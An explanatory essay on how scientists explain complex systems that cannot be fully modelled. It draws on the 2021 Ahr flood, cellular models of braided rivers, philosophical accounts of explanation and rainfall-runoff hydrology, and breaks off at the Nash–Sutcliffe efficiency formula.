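# Explaining complex systems that cannot be fully modelled: rivers, weather, engineering and large learned models

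## What counts as explaining a system

A scientific model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, usually a set of equations or a computer program, that people use to work out how that part behaves. Hydrologists use models to forecast floods, meteorologists to forecast storms, and engineers to check that a bridge will stand. None of these is a full model, which would describe every part and interaction of a system accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour in all conditions. They leave out most of what happens in a river or a cloud, and some of what they contain is false. Many still predict well. Whether they also explain anything depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have argued over since the 1940s.

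### Four requests about one flood

On 14 and 15 July 2021 a low-pressure system dropped up to 150 mm of rain within 15 to 18 hours on parts of the catchment of the Ahr, the land from which rain runs off into the river. The Ahr is 86 km long and drains the Eifel hills of western Germany into the Rhine. The water rose within a few hours to levels of up to 10 m. *It could have been much worse* (Vorogushyn, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of 134 people dead in the valley and two still missing. People who ask about such an event may want at least four different things.

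People may want to predict the next flood. Weather models gave some notice of the 2021 rain. The weather website Netweather (2021) reported that a forecast run of 11 July already showed very high rainfall over the region for the middle of the week. A planner needs to know how often such a flood comes. Vorogushyn and colleagues report an earlier estimate that the return period at the town of Altenahr, meaning the average interval between floods at least this large, is more than 8,500 years. Statisticians obtain such numbers by fitting a curve to past flood peaks. Here the records are short and the curve fits the extremes badly, so the estimate is very uncertain. Even a precise estimate would give no information about rain or soil.

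A description, by contrast, covers what happened, such as how much water came, where it went and how deep it stood. Even describing the Ahr flood took modelling, because the flood destroyed the gauges at Altenahr and Müsch and nobody has a measurement of the peak flow at either place. Researchers have reconstructed the Altenahr peak at 750 to 1,100 cubic metres per second. The previous highest flow on the instrumental record there was 236, in 2016.

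Someone who asks for an explanation of an event wants to know why it happened. Mohr, Ehret and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*, point to several coinciding conditions: the low-pressure system moved slowly, the air was unusually moist, the soils were already wet and the terrain is steep. Debris then blocked bottlenecks in the channels. The question can also be much narrower, such as why the water stood more than 2 m higher in 2021 than in an 1804 flood whose reconstructed peak flow was about the same. Vorogushyn and colleagues think that clogged bridges probably held the water back, and that denser settlement added to the effect.

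Finally, people ask what would have prevented it, and the answer depends on whether they mean the rain, the flooding or the deaths. No one could have stopped the rain. The water engineer Holger Schüttrumpf, in newspaper remarks relayed by the news service Clean Energy Wire, complains that Germany builds retention reservoirs too slowly, and expects that similar rain over a similar valley would flood much the same extent of land today. This is an expert's judgement, not the result of a simulation. The European flood warning system had alerted authorities days ahead, but according to Netweather the warnings did not reach everyone. Distributing them better might have saved lives, even if the flooding had been the same.

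Understanding is something a person has, and a computer can produce a correct forecast without anyone gaining it. A hydrologist understands a flood if she can use an explanation of it to work out roughly, before running any program, how different conditions would affect the water level. For example, she can tell that drier soils would have lowered the peak, or that a blocked bridge raises the water upstream.

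### Three accounts of explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the account that most later accounts respond to. They define an explanation as a deductive argument whose premises state general laws and "antecedent conditions" (facts that held before or during the event) and whose conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true and testable, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws. Their first example is the mercury in a thermometer, which drops briefly before it rises when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. The glass warms and expands first, so the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms too, and rises because it expands more than glass does. To explain the Ahr flood in this way, we would deduce a flood of roughly that size from the laws of motion, the conservation of mass, and the fact that so much rain fell on wet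 soil and steep slopes.

On this view, prediction and explanation have the same logical form and differ only in whether someone gives the argument before or after the event. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore accept that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. They count "the car overturned because a tyre burst" as an incomplete explanation, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

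The main problem is that sound predictions and derivations can fail to explain anything. The philosopher of science James Woodward reviews the standard cases in his survey *Explanation*. A storm can be predicted from a barometer reading, but the reading does not cause the storm, because changes in air pressure produce both. The same rain flooded the Ahr and its neighbour, the Erft. Someone watching the Erft rise would have had good reason to expect high water on the Ahr, but a dam across the Erft would not have protected Altenahr.

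In another of Woodward's cases, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. The same laws of optics let one deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow is not the reason why the pole is that tall. One reconstruction of the Ahr's peak flow also works backward from effect to cause. It derives a flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second or more from the lines of debris that the water left behind, the surveyed shape of the valley, and Manning's equation, which links the flow in a channel to its depth, slope and roughness. The calculation is useful as description, but the debris lines are not the reason why so much water came down.

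Wesley Salmon, who supplied the barometer case, concluded that explanations must trace physical processes and where they interact. He distinguished the causal history leading up to an event from the inner workings that make it up. Later philosophers developed the idea under the name of mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", and hold that describing a phenomenon's mechanism explains it. In one of their examples, a nerve cell releases molecules that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, changing its electrical state. They confine their claim to neurobiology and molecular biology, and leave open how far it extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that has since become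 common, and uses the greenhouse effect as an illustration. This definition drops the word "regular" to include mechanisms that run only once. It therefore covers the Ahr flood, in which rain ran off over the surface, normally dry gullies turned into streams, steep slopes carried the water quickly to the river, and debris dammed it at the bridges.

Someone can trace a process without learning which of its features matter. Woodward takes an objection to Salmon from Christopher Hitchcock, who considers a billiard cue that leaves blue chalk on a ball. When that ball hits another, it passes on some of the chalk. The chalk and the momentum travel along the same path, but only the momentum affects where the balls go.

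Woodward's own proposal starts from that difference. He argues that an explanation shows how an outcome depends on its conditions, and so answers what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The dependence is tested by an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system or model to see what follows. To support a causal claim, the intervention can affect the outcome only through the part it changes. Lengthening the flagpole lengthens its shadow, but tilting the lamp to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the height of the pole.

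Vorogushyn and colleagues intervened on a model of the Ahr in this way. They moved the recorded rainfall of July 2021 across the map in steps of about 4.5 km, fed each version into a model of how the catchment turns rain into river flow, and passed the results to another model that computes where the water spreads. Shifting the rain 15 to 25 km east raised the peak at Altenahr by about 32%, and on some tributaries by up to 160%, because much of the heaviest rain had fallen just outside the catchment. *A downward-counterfactual analysis of flash floods in Germany* describes a similar experiment, in which the worst position of the same rain raised the simulated peak from 1,004 to 1,311 cubic metres per second, or by 31%. The third account can therefore also explain the flood, by saying that the peak was as high as it was, and no higher, partly because of where the rain fell.

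Such answers hold only over a certain range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with a spring, whose pull grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it stretches too far and breaks. The rule supports what-if answers only within that range and is wrong beyond it. The close agreement between the two flood studies is reassuring, but both are interventions on models, and nobody can move a real storm to check them.

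The three accounts are easier to combine than one would expect from their history. Woodward grants that a derivation from laws is often a very good way to show what depends on what. A description of a mechanism, meaning the parts, activities and organisation that together produce a phenomenon, can do the same. An explanation, then, is an account of why or how something happens that includes what would have happened if certain things had been different. Even philosophers who agree on the rest dispute how much detail an explanation needs.

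### The vocabulary of modelling

The flood studies also supply examples of the terms that modellers use. A parameter is a number in a model that someone sets and the model does not compute. Mohr and colleagues needed a measure of how wet the ground was before the storm, and used an index that adds up the rain of the previous 30 days and gives older rain less weight. In its usual form the index is

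API = P₁k + P₂k² + … + P₃₀k³⁰

where Pₙ is the rain that fell n days earlier and k is a parameter between 0 and 1. They set k to 0.9, following earlier studies. Ten millimetres of rain from ten days before then count as about 3.5 mm. Had they chosen 0.8, the same rain would have counted as about 1.1 mm.

Calibration is the adjustment of parameters until a model's output matches past observations. It ties the model to the data used in calibration. Vorogushyn and colleagues had radar-based rainfall data on a 1 km grid, but drove their catchment model mainly with a much coarser dataset, partly because they had calibrated the model with it.

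Validation means testing whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose, although some authors reserve the word for proof that a model is true and doubt that such proof is possible. Vorogushyn and colleagues, for example, wanted to estimate relative changes, such as a peak one third higher than the real one. A model can be good enough for that but not for predicting whether the water will reach the first floor of a house.

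An idealisation is a deliberately false assumption in a model, such as a surface without friction. The flood experiments idealise by moving the rain across the map as one rigid piece, which assumes that a storm would drop exactly the same rain over other hills. Vorogushyn and colleagues argue that moving it a short distance should cause limited error, because the heaviest rain of July 2021 lined up more with the track of the moist air than with the high ground. This argument is weaker for longer distances.

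Abstraction means leaving out detail without saying anything false. For example, a figure for the flow at Altenahr leaves out the route each litre took to get there, but is no less accurate as a result.

The models discussed so far use equations that people wrote. In a learned model, training sets the internal numbers, called weights. A program repeatedly compares the model's output with known examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training resembles calibration, and there is no sharp line between them. But a hydrologist who calibrates the rate at which a soil drains knows beforehand what that number represents, whereas nobody assigns a meaning to an individual weight, before or after training.

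### Four reasons why a full model is missing

Sometimes people do not know the laws behind an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss the collapse of cotton prices in autumn 1946, which newspapers traced to one large speculator who began to sell and smaller ones who panicked and followed him. The explanation relies on regularities in how people behave when they fear for their money, and Hempel and Oppenheim concede that no one could state these with any precision.

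In other cases the laws are known well enough, but no one can measure the state of the system they apply to. Water authorities estimate a river's flow from its level, using a relation worked out for each gauge. Mohr and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty at about 15 to 20% for a gauge in working order. The wetness index above likewise stands in for the water in the soil, which nobody had measured throughout the Eifel.

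A system may also have known equations that cannot be solved at a fine enough resolution. Weather services divide the atmosphere into cells and compute one value per cell for each quantity, such as temperature or wind. The German weather service's forecasts of the 2021 storm used cells 7 km across for Europe and 2.2 km across for Germany, but a rising column of air inside a thundercloud can be narrower than either. The Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *One year after the flood* quotes a researcher who wants global climate models with at least ten times finer resolution in space and time, so that they can represent the processes behind such extremes. Ten times as many cells in each horizontal direction and ten times as many time steps would require a thousand times as much computing, even with no extra vertical layers.

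Lastly, the full description may be available but too large for anyone to grasp. Woodward's discussion of gases describes a similar case. A container of gas may hold some 6 × 10²³ molecules, too many for anyone to follow, and even a complete record of their paths would not show which other paths would have led to the same pressure, or what would have led to a different one. No one has such a record for a gas, but a full description does exist for a trained neural network, a learned model built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Anyone with the file can read every weight, run the model on any input and inspect every intermediate number. Yet the largest networks have many billions of weights, and reading them does not explain why a given input led to a given output.

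Models of rivers and weather are limited mostly by incomplete measurements and by equations that computers cannot solve finely enough, though some processes, such as debris jamming a bridge, also lack a simple law. More gauges, better radar and faster computers reduce the first two problems. They do little to help someone understand a trained network, where the measurements are already complete and the computation is exact. That person still needs a description of the network short enough to use.

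## Braided rivers: an explanation that leaves out most of the physics

A braided river flows in several channels that divide around bars of sand or gravel and rejoin downstream. The channels keep shifting as old ones fill up, new ones open, and islands wear away in one place and grow in another. Examples are the Waimakariri in New Zealand and the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh. Such rivers may have little else in common. *Validation of braided-stream models* (Sapozhnikov, Murray and colleagues, 1998) compares a sandy reach of the Brahmaputra, 15 km wide, with the Aichilik in Alaska, which runs over gravel, is about 500 m wide and is more than ten times as steep.

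Water in a braided river speeds up and slows down, spirals where channels meet, sorts the grains on the bed by size and undercuts the banks. In the early 1990s it was unclear which of these processes a river needs to braid. Murray and Paola (1994), in *A cellular model of braided rivers*, investigated this with a computer model that contains very few of them. They wanted to explain why rivers braid in general, not to forecast the channels of a particular one.

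### The rules of the model

The model represents the river bed as a grid of square cells, each with its own height. The grid starts as an even downhill slope with small random bumps, which are the only random element in the model. The computer then applies a few fixed rules tens of thousands of times.

Each round begins with water entering at the top of the grid. Each cell passes all its water to the three cells below it, one straight ahead and two diagonal, with more water going where the slope is steeper. The water moves down row by row until it reaches the bottom edge.

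The water carries sediment with it. How much sediment passes from a cell to one of its neighbours depends on the flow between them, Q, and on the slope between them, S. One version of the rule is

sediment = K(QS + CQ)ᵐ

The constant K sets the overall rate. C lets the water move sediment across flat or slightly uphill ground, as happens in places in real rivers. The exponent m matters most. If m is 1, doubling the flow doubles the sediment, and if m is larger, the sediment more than doubles. Sapozhnikov and colleagues, who include both inventors of the model, use a value of about 2.5, which they estimated from measurements on laboratory streams and natural gravel rivers. Those measurements describe whole rivers, so 2.5 is a reasonable choice for the model, but nobody has measured m for small patches of bed.

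Another rule moves a little sediment sideways, down any slope that runs across the flow, so steep banks crumble into the channel. At the end of the round, each cell rises or sinks by the difference between the sediment that came in and what went out, and the next round starts with the altered bed.

The model leaves out water depth, current speed and grain size, and it has no physical units of length or time. Leaving out grain size is an abstraction, but the rule for dividing the water is an idealisation, because real water has momentum and may flow past a steeper slope instead of turning down it.

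### Why joining streams dig and dividing streams deposit

Suppose two streams run down the same slope, each with a flow of 1 in arbitrary units, and each carries sediment equal to its flow to the power 2.5. Each then carries 1 unit of sediment, so 2 units arrive where they join. The merged stream has a flow of 2 and can carry 2²·⁵, about 5.7 units. It picks up the other 3.7 from its bed, which deepens the channel.

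Where a stream forks, it deposits sediment instead. A stream with a flow of 2 arrives with 5.7 units of sediment and divides into two equal branches, which together can carry only 2 units. The remaining 3.7 units settle and build a bar. An unequal fork deposits somewhat less, because branches with flows of 1.5 and 0.5 can together carry about 2.9 units, nearly all of it in the larger branch.

With an exponent of 1, the merged stream could carry exactly the 2 units that arrive, and neither joining nor dividing would change the bed. Sapozhnikov and colleagues illustrate the step with an exponent of 2, which lets the merged stream carry 4 units. The effect is then weaker but in the same direction.

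Both changes reinforce themselves. A growing bar pushes the water apart, which causes more sediment to settle. A deepening channel draws in water from the sides, which increases the digging. But the bed falls less steeply beyond a scoured hole, which slows the digging. If we ignore C, the merged stream carries exactly 2 units once its slope has dropped to about two thirds of the original, and it then stops digging. Meanwhile, sediment from the hole has started a bar where the flow next spreads out. Deep, narrow stretches therefore alternate with wide, shallow ones, and the pattern keeps changing.

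### Which rules the model can do without

Murray and Paola (1997), in *Properties of a cellular braided-stream model*, changed the rules to see what would happen to the braiding.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Sediment rises only in proportion to flow (exponent of 1) | No braiding |
| Sediment depends on flow alone, not on slope | Braiding, but in the long run the bed becomes unrealistically uneven |
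| No sediment moves below a minimum strength of flow | No noticeable difference |
| No sideways movement of sediment | Braiding starts, but the channels do not keep shifting as they should |
| Different starting bed | No lasting difference, provided that sediment can move sideways |
| Eroded sediment cannot settle again | A tree-like network, in which streams join but do not divide |

Without sideways movement, runs tend to end with one very deep channel from which the water cannot escape. The last row of the table links two landscapes that nobody had connected in this way before. The same rules produce tree-shaped networks where streams cut into sticky ground and carry the eroded material away, and braids where the material soon settles again.

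Each row is an intervention in Woodward's sense. In 1994, Murray and Paola concluded from such experiments that braiding requires only sediment that moves along the bed and water that is free to spread sideways. The experiments establish this for the model, but not whether it also holds for rivers.

### Explaining without forecasting

The philosopher of science Alisa Bokulich uses the braided river to argue that scientists explain and predict with different models. A model like Murray and Paola's includes only the few interactions that cause rivers to braid, and is useless for forecasting the channels of the Waimakariri. A detailed simulation may forecast them better, but has so many interacting parts that it gives little insight into why the channels form. Bokulich claims only that geomorphologists, who study how landforms change, in fact use different models for the two aims, not that the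 aims must always conflict. In her view, an account that includes far more than the phenomenon requires is also a worse explanation, even for a reader who could take it all in.

Murray (2003) drew a similar distinction in a conference talk between simulation models, meant as miniature versions of a particular place, and exploratory models, which help explain why some puzzling behaviour occurs. But prediction does not always need finer detail. *Reducing Model Complexity for Explanation and Prediction* (Murray, 2007) argues that formulas fitted to large-scale behaviour predict it more reliably than formulas for much smaller processes do.

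If wrong forecasts do not count against an explanatory model, something else must be able to. Bokulich's answer relies on robustness analysis, which the biologist Richard Levins made prominent in 1966 and which means checking whether a result survives changes to the assumptions behind it. In Murray and Paola's experiments, braiding appears under several different sediment rules and over a wide range of settings, so it does not depend on one arbitrary choice. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, two of Levins's critics, accept that such checks within a model are useful, but warn that a robust result may still be false of the world. Bokulich agrees, and therefore also uses robustness to pick out the predictions worth testing in the field.

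Her example is a model of rip currents by Murray and others. Rip currents are narrow seaward flows, some of which appear without warning and vanish within tens of minutes. The model produced currents with realistic speeds, widths and spacings, but the modellers gave this match little weight because they had tuned two poorly known parameters to get it. They looked instead for trends that appeared whatever the parameter values. The model produced fewer rip currents when the incoming waves varied more in height and when the beach was steeper. Observations at three beaches in southern California showed both trends, and some rival models had predicted otherwise.

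Tests of the river model have concentrated on the pattern of channels. Sapozhnikov and colleagues used aerial photographs and a satellite image to measure the total width of all channels at successive cross-sections. They plotted each width against the one before it, and the resulting cloud of points shows how abruptly a river widens and narrows. Then they computed how far the points of one cloud would have to move, on average, to reproduce another. Three real rivers differed from each other by 0.026 of their average width. The model differed from the real rivers by 0.035 or 0.038, depending on the sediment rule. The model comes close, but the real rivers resemble each other more, and a statistical test suggested that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the closeness comes from calibration, because the team chose one parameter to best match one of the three rivers.

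They also found that a small part of a real braided river looks statistically like a larger part if you stretch it more along the river than across it. The same is true of mature model rivers, but on average the stretching has to be more uneven. The difference may come from the grid's straight side walls or from the model's rules.

Passing these tests is some evidence for a model because a model can fail them. With other settings, the cellular model produced a visibly braided river whose widths changed too abruptly. Still, a matching pattern does not establish the mechanism behind it. *Exploratory Modeling* (Larsen, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) describes a case from northern peat bogs, where ridges and hollows form a maze. Researchers switched the proposed causes on and off in a model and found that either a shortage of water alone or a shortage of water combined with a build-up of nutrients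 could produce the maze. Nutrient levels in the soil under the ridges would be lowest in one case and highest in the other. Sampling then showed one arrangement in a bog near the sea and the other in an inland bog. The same pattern therefore had different causes in the two bogs, which comparing patterns alone could not have revealed.

### The physics that the model gets wrong

In *Braided rivers and the question of sufficient physics*, Lane (2005) objects that the treatment of flow and sediment in simplified braided-river models is "not correct", because it does not follow from the basic equations of motion. He computed the flow over detailed terrain data for a gravel river 1 km wide and 3 km long, and checked which forces mattered, where and when. He also considered where the river had eroded and deposited sediment. He thinks a braided-river model needs more physics than the existing simplified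 ones have, but less than the full equations for depth-averaged flow.

Omitting most of the physics causes errors in the cellular model. Larsen and colleagues report that it does not scale properly and reproduces neither the observed number of channels nor strongly winding ones. A later model by Andrew Nicholas avoided these faults by solving the equations for shallow water, with a correction for the spiralling flow in bends, but it required a supercomputer.

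Delft3D, a program that engineers use for rivers and coasts, includes more of the physics. Williams, Measures and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of a numerical model to reproduce event‐scale erosion and deposition distributions*, used it to simulate a single flood along 2.5 km of the Rees River in New Zealand. They surveyed the bed before and after the flood with laser scanners and estimated the depth of the flooded parts from photographs. The simulation used cells about 3 m long, time steps of 0.6 seconds and grains of many sizes. The team needed 38 runs to get a reasonable starting version, then varied its settings one at a time and combined the best.

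| | Observed | Delft3D |
|---|---|---|
| Sediment eroded (m³) | 37,024 ± 10,551 | 40,459 |
| Sediment deposited (m³) | 27,692 ± 9,842 | 40,297 |
| Average number of channels across the river | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Channel junctions per square kilometre | 91 | 83 |

The simulated erosion lies within the measurement error. The simulated deposition is 46% above the measured value and outside the error range, perhaps because nobody knew how much sediment entered from upstream. The simulated bed rose and fell in roughly the right places, but the banks did not retreat at the right rates, and in some runs a channel moved in the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues tuned Delft3D on the same flood they compared it with, so the table shows how well the program can fit a past flood but not how well it would forecast the next one.

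The cellular model has no physical unit of length, so it could not have produced the volumes in this table or the density of junctions. It does give a channel count, but for braided rivers in general rather than for the Rees. When Williams and colleagues switched off bank erosion, however, Delft3D produced channels that were too deep and rather straight, much as the cellular model does when sediment cannot move sideways. This agreement supports Murray and Paola's account of how braiding keeps going. Nicholas's results also help answer Lane's objection. If a river still braids in a model with far better flow physics, then errors in the simple rule for water are probably not what makes the cellular model braid.

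Satellite images provide a check that does not require a flow model. Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Single- and multithread rivers originate from (im)balance between lateral erosion and accretion*, tracked the channels of 84 rivers over 36 years. A river with a single channel builds up one bank as fast as it erodes the other, so the channel moves but keeps its width. In rivers with several channels, erosion outpaces the build-up, and each channel widens until it splits. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the study's senior author works, the surplus material eroded from the banks settles on the river bottom and eventually forms bars and islands.

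The cellular model would lead one to expect sediment to settle in a widening channel and split the flow, but the satellite study gives the banks a larger role. Murray and Paola say that sideways erosion keeps braiding going but is not needed to start it, whereas Chadwick and colleagues say that it drives the splitting. Chadwick and colleagues also call the origin of channel patterns "poorly understood", three decades after the cellular model appeared, so they evidently do not think the model settled the question.

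Murray and Paola's short list of essentials does not include changes in flow either. Eos' *More braided rivers from increasing flow variability* summarises a 2026 study of 97 multi-channel river reaches by Zhao and colleagues, in which intermittent flow played a key role in how the rivers evolved. The two findings are compatible, because changes in flow can make a great difference to how a river braids even if rivers would braid without them.

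### How much detail an explanation needs

*When mechanistic models explain*, by the philosopher Craver, points out that Ptolemy's system of circles predicts where the planets will appear in the sky but does not explain their positions, just as a barometer forecasts a storm without explaining it. For Craver, an explanation has to describe the parts and activities that really produce the phenomenon. A "how-possibly" model, which describes parts that could produce it, is not enough. Descriptions of mechanisms also vary in completeness, from sketches, where words such as "encode" or "activate" may hide gaps, to an ideal description that contains everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon.

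Craver's main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. There is a voltage across the outer membrane of a nerve cell, and during an impulse it briefly reverses, as sodium ions flow in and potassium ions then flow out. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as an electrical circuit and used Ohm's law to compute the currents. For this they needed the membrane's conductance, meaning how easily each kind of ion passes through, which changes with the voltage. They had no law for these changes. So they measured them in the giant nerve fibre of a squid, and chose equations that fitted the curves. For potassium they used

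conductance = maximum conductance × n⁴

where n is a number between 0 and 1 that rises and falls at rates set by the voltage. One can read n⁴ as the chance that four independent gates are all open. Hodgkin and Huxley had considered something of the kind, but warned that the good fit was no evidence for it. They had chosen the fourth power partly for convenience, and a higher one might have fitted slightly better.

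Their equations reproduced the impulse closely, yet they denied having explained how the membrane changes its conductance. Craver thinks they were right. Biologists supplied the explanation over the following decades by discovering protein channels that open and close in the membrane. The potassium channel turned out to have four voltage-sensing parts. These discoveries showed what the original equation described.

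Murray and Paola's sediment rule resembles the potassium equation in that its exponent comes from measurements, and the model does not explain why a stronger current carries disproportionately more gravel. By Craver's standard, the model explains how bars form if sediment behaves this way, but not why sediment behaves this way. Delft3D does not fully close this gap, because it also relies on fitted transport formulas, which Williams and colleagues say are right to within a factor of two about two thirds of the time. Lane's objection also raises the worry that the cellular model shows only how rivers could braid.

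Arnon Levy (2014), in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that the nerve model leaves out the molecules on purpose and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the sum of many small events. Levy has a point, because the equations show how the impulse would change if there were less sodium outside the cell, and so explain a good deal about the impulse. But they explain very little about the membrane, because they do not show what would happen if a channel protein had a different shape.

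Craver's talk of ideal completeness led critics to accuse him and other mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. His colleague David Kaplan wrote in 2011 that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Taken literally, this would mean that Delft3D explains braiding better than the cellular model, and that a list of every pebble in the Rees would explain it better still. Craver did not go that far. He restricts the ideal description to relevant factors, and says that people would find it unwieldy and learn nothing from it.

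Craver and Kaplan answered the charge in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) by arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the exact contrast one wants to explain. We can ask why a river braids rather than keeping to one channel, or why a flood eroded 40,000 cubic metres of its bed rather than 25,000. Grain size hardly matters to the first question, if Murray and Paola are right, but it matters a great deal to the second. When Williams and colleagues roughly doubled the size of all the grains in Delft3D, erosion fell by 40%. Craver and Kaplan can therefore prefer the cellular model for the first question and Delft3D for the second.

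Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel (2021), in *Compare and Contrast*, think this reply needs more work. Mechanists usually test whether a part is relevant by changing it and seeing whether the phenomenon changes too, and it is not obvious how to apply that test to a contrast between two phenomena. The demand for detail may also return. If the movement of gravel is relevant to braiding, then so, it seems, are the forces on each stone and the molecules that exert them. Kohár and Krickel offer solutions to both problems. For the river, there is a natural place to stop adding detail, since any account of the stones that yields an exponent above 1 leads to braiding in the model.

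Michael Strevens makes this kind of stopping point part of his theory in *Depth* (2008). He starts with a detailed causal account from which the event follows, then removes details or makes them vaguer as long as the event still follows. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. For braiding, this procedure changes "an exponent of 2.5" to "an exponent above 1" and the random bumps to "some unevenness", and it removes the minimum strength of flow. False assumptions about things that make no difference do no harm. The textbook derivation of the gas laws, for instance, assumes that molecules never collide with each other, and Strevens takes this false assumption as a way to convey that collisions do not matter to the result.

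On Strevens's theory, therefore, Delft3D's many grain sizes make it a worse explanation of why rivers braid at all, a stronger criticism than Craver and Kaplan need to make. His theory also turns Lane's complaint into a question that research can answer, which is whether the false part of the rule for water makes a difference to braiding. Nicholas's model suggests that the false part makes no difference to whether rivers braid, although it does affect how many channels form and how much they wind.

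Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) that listing the features a simple model shares with a real system is not enough to show why the model explains it. They discuss a model fluid whose particles hop about on a grid. It differs from real liquids in detail but flows as they do. They think it explains the flow of real fluids because physicists can show mathematically why differences between fluids stop mattering at large scales. This puts the model and the real fluids in one class, so the model can stand in for them. Marc Lange objects that if belonging to the same class lets the model explain a real fluid, the real fluid should explain the model just as well. He also doubts that Batterman and Rice can do without shared features.

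Batterman and Rice's demand applies to the braided river because the similarity between the Brahmaputra and the Aichilik is surprising. Murray and Paola showed by experiment that many details make no difference in their model, but no one has given a comparable derivation of why width, slope and grain size make so little difference to the patterns of real rivers. Batterman and Rice would therefore agree with Craver that the explanation is incomplete, though a better account of how stones move would not be enough to satisfy them.

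Suppose someone derived the exponent of 2.5 from the physics of how a current moves gravel. For Craver, this would fill the largest gap in the explanation of braiding. Craver and Kaplan would count the exact value as progress only on questions whose answers depend on it, such as how deep the channels become. Strevens would leave the exact value out of an explanation of why rivers braid, though he could use the reason it is above 1. Batterman and Rice would ask whether the derivation also shows why sand and gravel behave alike. Bokulich could welcome the derivation without concluding that Murray and Paola's explanation had needed it.

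## Rainfall and river flow: different models that fit equally well

Hydrologists usually test a model by feeding it past rainfall and comparing the flow it computes with the flow measured at a gauge. Very different models can pass this test equally well, much as the two peat bogs in the previous section showed the same pattern for different reasons. The choice between such models hardly matters for forecasting tomorrow's water level, but it matters a great deal for explaining why the river rose or predicting how it would respond if a town paved over part of the catchment.

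### From rainfall to flow

The simplest forecasts use a unit hydrograph, a curve that shows how the river responds to one unit of runoff, such as 1 mm of water from the whole catchment. To compare flow with rain easily, hydrologists often give flow in millimetres, as the depth the water would have if spread over the catchment. Suppose 1 mm of runoff produces flows of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 mm in four successive hours. If a storm produces 10 mm of runoff in its first hour and 5 mm in its second, the forecaster multiplies the curve by 10 and by 5, shifts the second copy by an hour and adds the two. The forecast flows are 1, 4.5, 5, 3.5 and 1 mm, with the peak in the third hour.

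This method assumes that twice the rain gives twice the flow. It works well, particularly in larger catchments, but Beven (2001) points out in *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?* that flow is proportional only to "effective" rainfall, the part that runs off into the river. How much of the rain is effective depends on how much fell and how wet the ground already was. The forecaster has to estimate this before using the curve, and making the estimate is harder than using the curve.

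Storage models include that step. They treat the catchment as a few tanks of water that fill with rain, lose water to evaporation and drain into each other and the river. The simplest tank is the linear store, whose outflow is its contents divided by a time constant, k. A store with a k of 10 hours that holds 5 mm releases water at 0.5 mm per hour. If no more water comes in, its contents fall to 37% of that amount after 10 hours. SIMHYD, a typical storage model, has seven parameters and computes daily flow from rainfall and the amount of water the air could take up.

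In 1969 Freeze and Harlan published a blueprint for models that, unlike the tanks, represent particular places in the catchment. Such a model divides the catchment into cells and uses physical equations to compute how water moves through each one. The main equation is the Richards equation, which describes flow through soil whose pores hold both water and air. Hydrologists call these models "physically based". Their supporters hoped they would be more realistic than models fitted to past flows, and would therefore still work under conditions no one had yet observed.

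### Why the grid models disappointed

Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, built an early model of this kind for his 1975 doctoral thesis. It represented the East Twin, a British catchment of 21 hectares, as a set of hillslope segments. The model failed to reproduce the flow in the stream, the level of the water table, or the uneven way water entered the stream from the slopes. Beven partly blames the mesh, which was coarse because computers were so slow that a simulation could take longer than the events it simulated. He never published these results, and recalls that it was far easier at the time to publish simulations of imaginary catchments.

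Computers have improved greatly since then, but Beven thinks other problems remain. One is that a patch of ground does not behave as if its average properties applied everywhere. If half of a model cell can absorb 5 mm of rain per hour and the other half 25 mm, a model that uses the average of 15 mm produces no runoff when it rains at 15 mm per hour. In reality, the first half sheds 10 mm per hour, and some of that may reach a stream. Soil scientists measure soil properties on small samples, but a model cell may be 10 m to 1 km wide, and no instrument directly measures the properties of a whole cell.

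The models also need hundreds or thousands of parameter values. Modellers take many of these from published tables for different soils and plants, but the values in the tables came from fitting models at other sites. In Beven's experience, a given value may produce a good or a bad simulation depending on the other values used with it, so individually sensible values can still give poor results together.

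Both problems arise from what Beven (2000), in *Uniqueness of place and process representations in hydrological modelling*, calls the uniqueness of place. Even with perfect equations, a hydrologist would need to know the soil, cracks and rock under a particular catchment, and most of that is out of sight. Satellites show little below the surface, and turning their readings into soil moisture requires another model with its own parameters. Beven considers it misleading to compare hydrology with weather forecasting, which finer grids have clearly improved, because the flow of water through soil depends everywhere on pores and surfaces that no one can map. He had already described the use of distributed models as "more an exercise in prophecy than prediction" in *Prophecy, reality and uncertainty in distributed hydrological modelling* (1993).

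A failed simulation from 1975 is weak evidence against today's models. The argument from uniqueness is a stronger objection, because faster computers do not provide more information about what is underground.

### Scoring a model against the gauge

Hydrologists commonly score simulated flow with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, named after the two authors who introduced it in 1970:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − simulated flow)² / Σ(observed flow − mean observed flow)²

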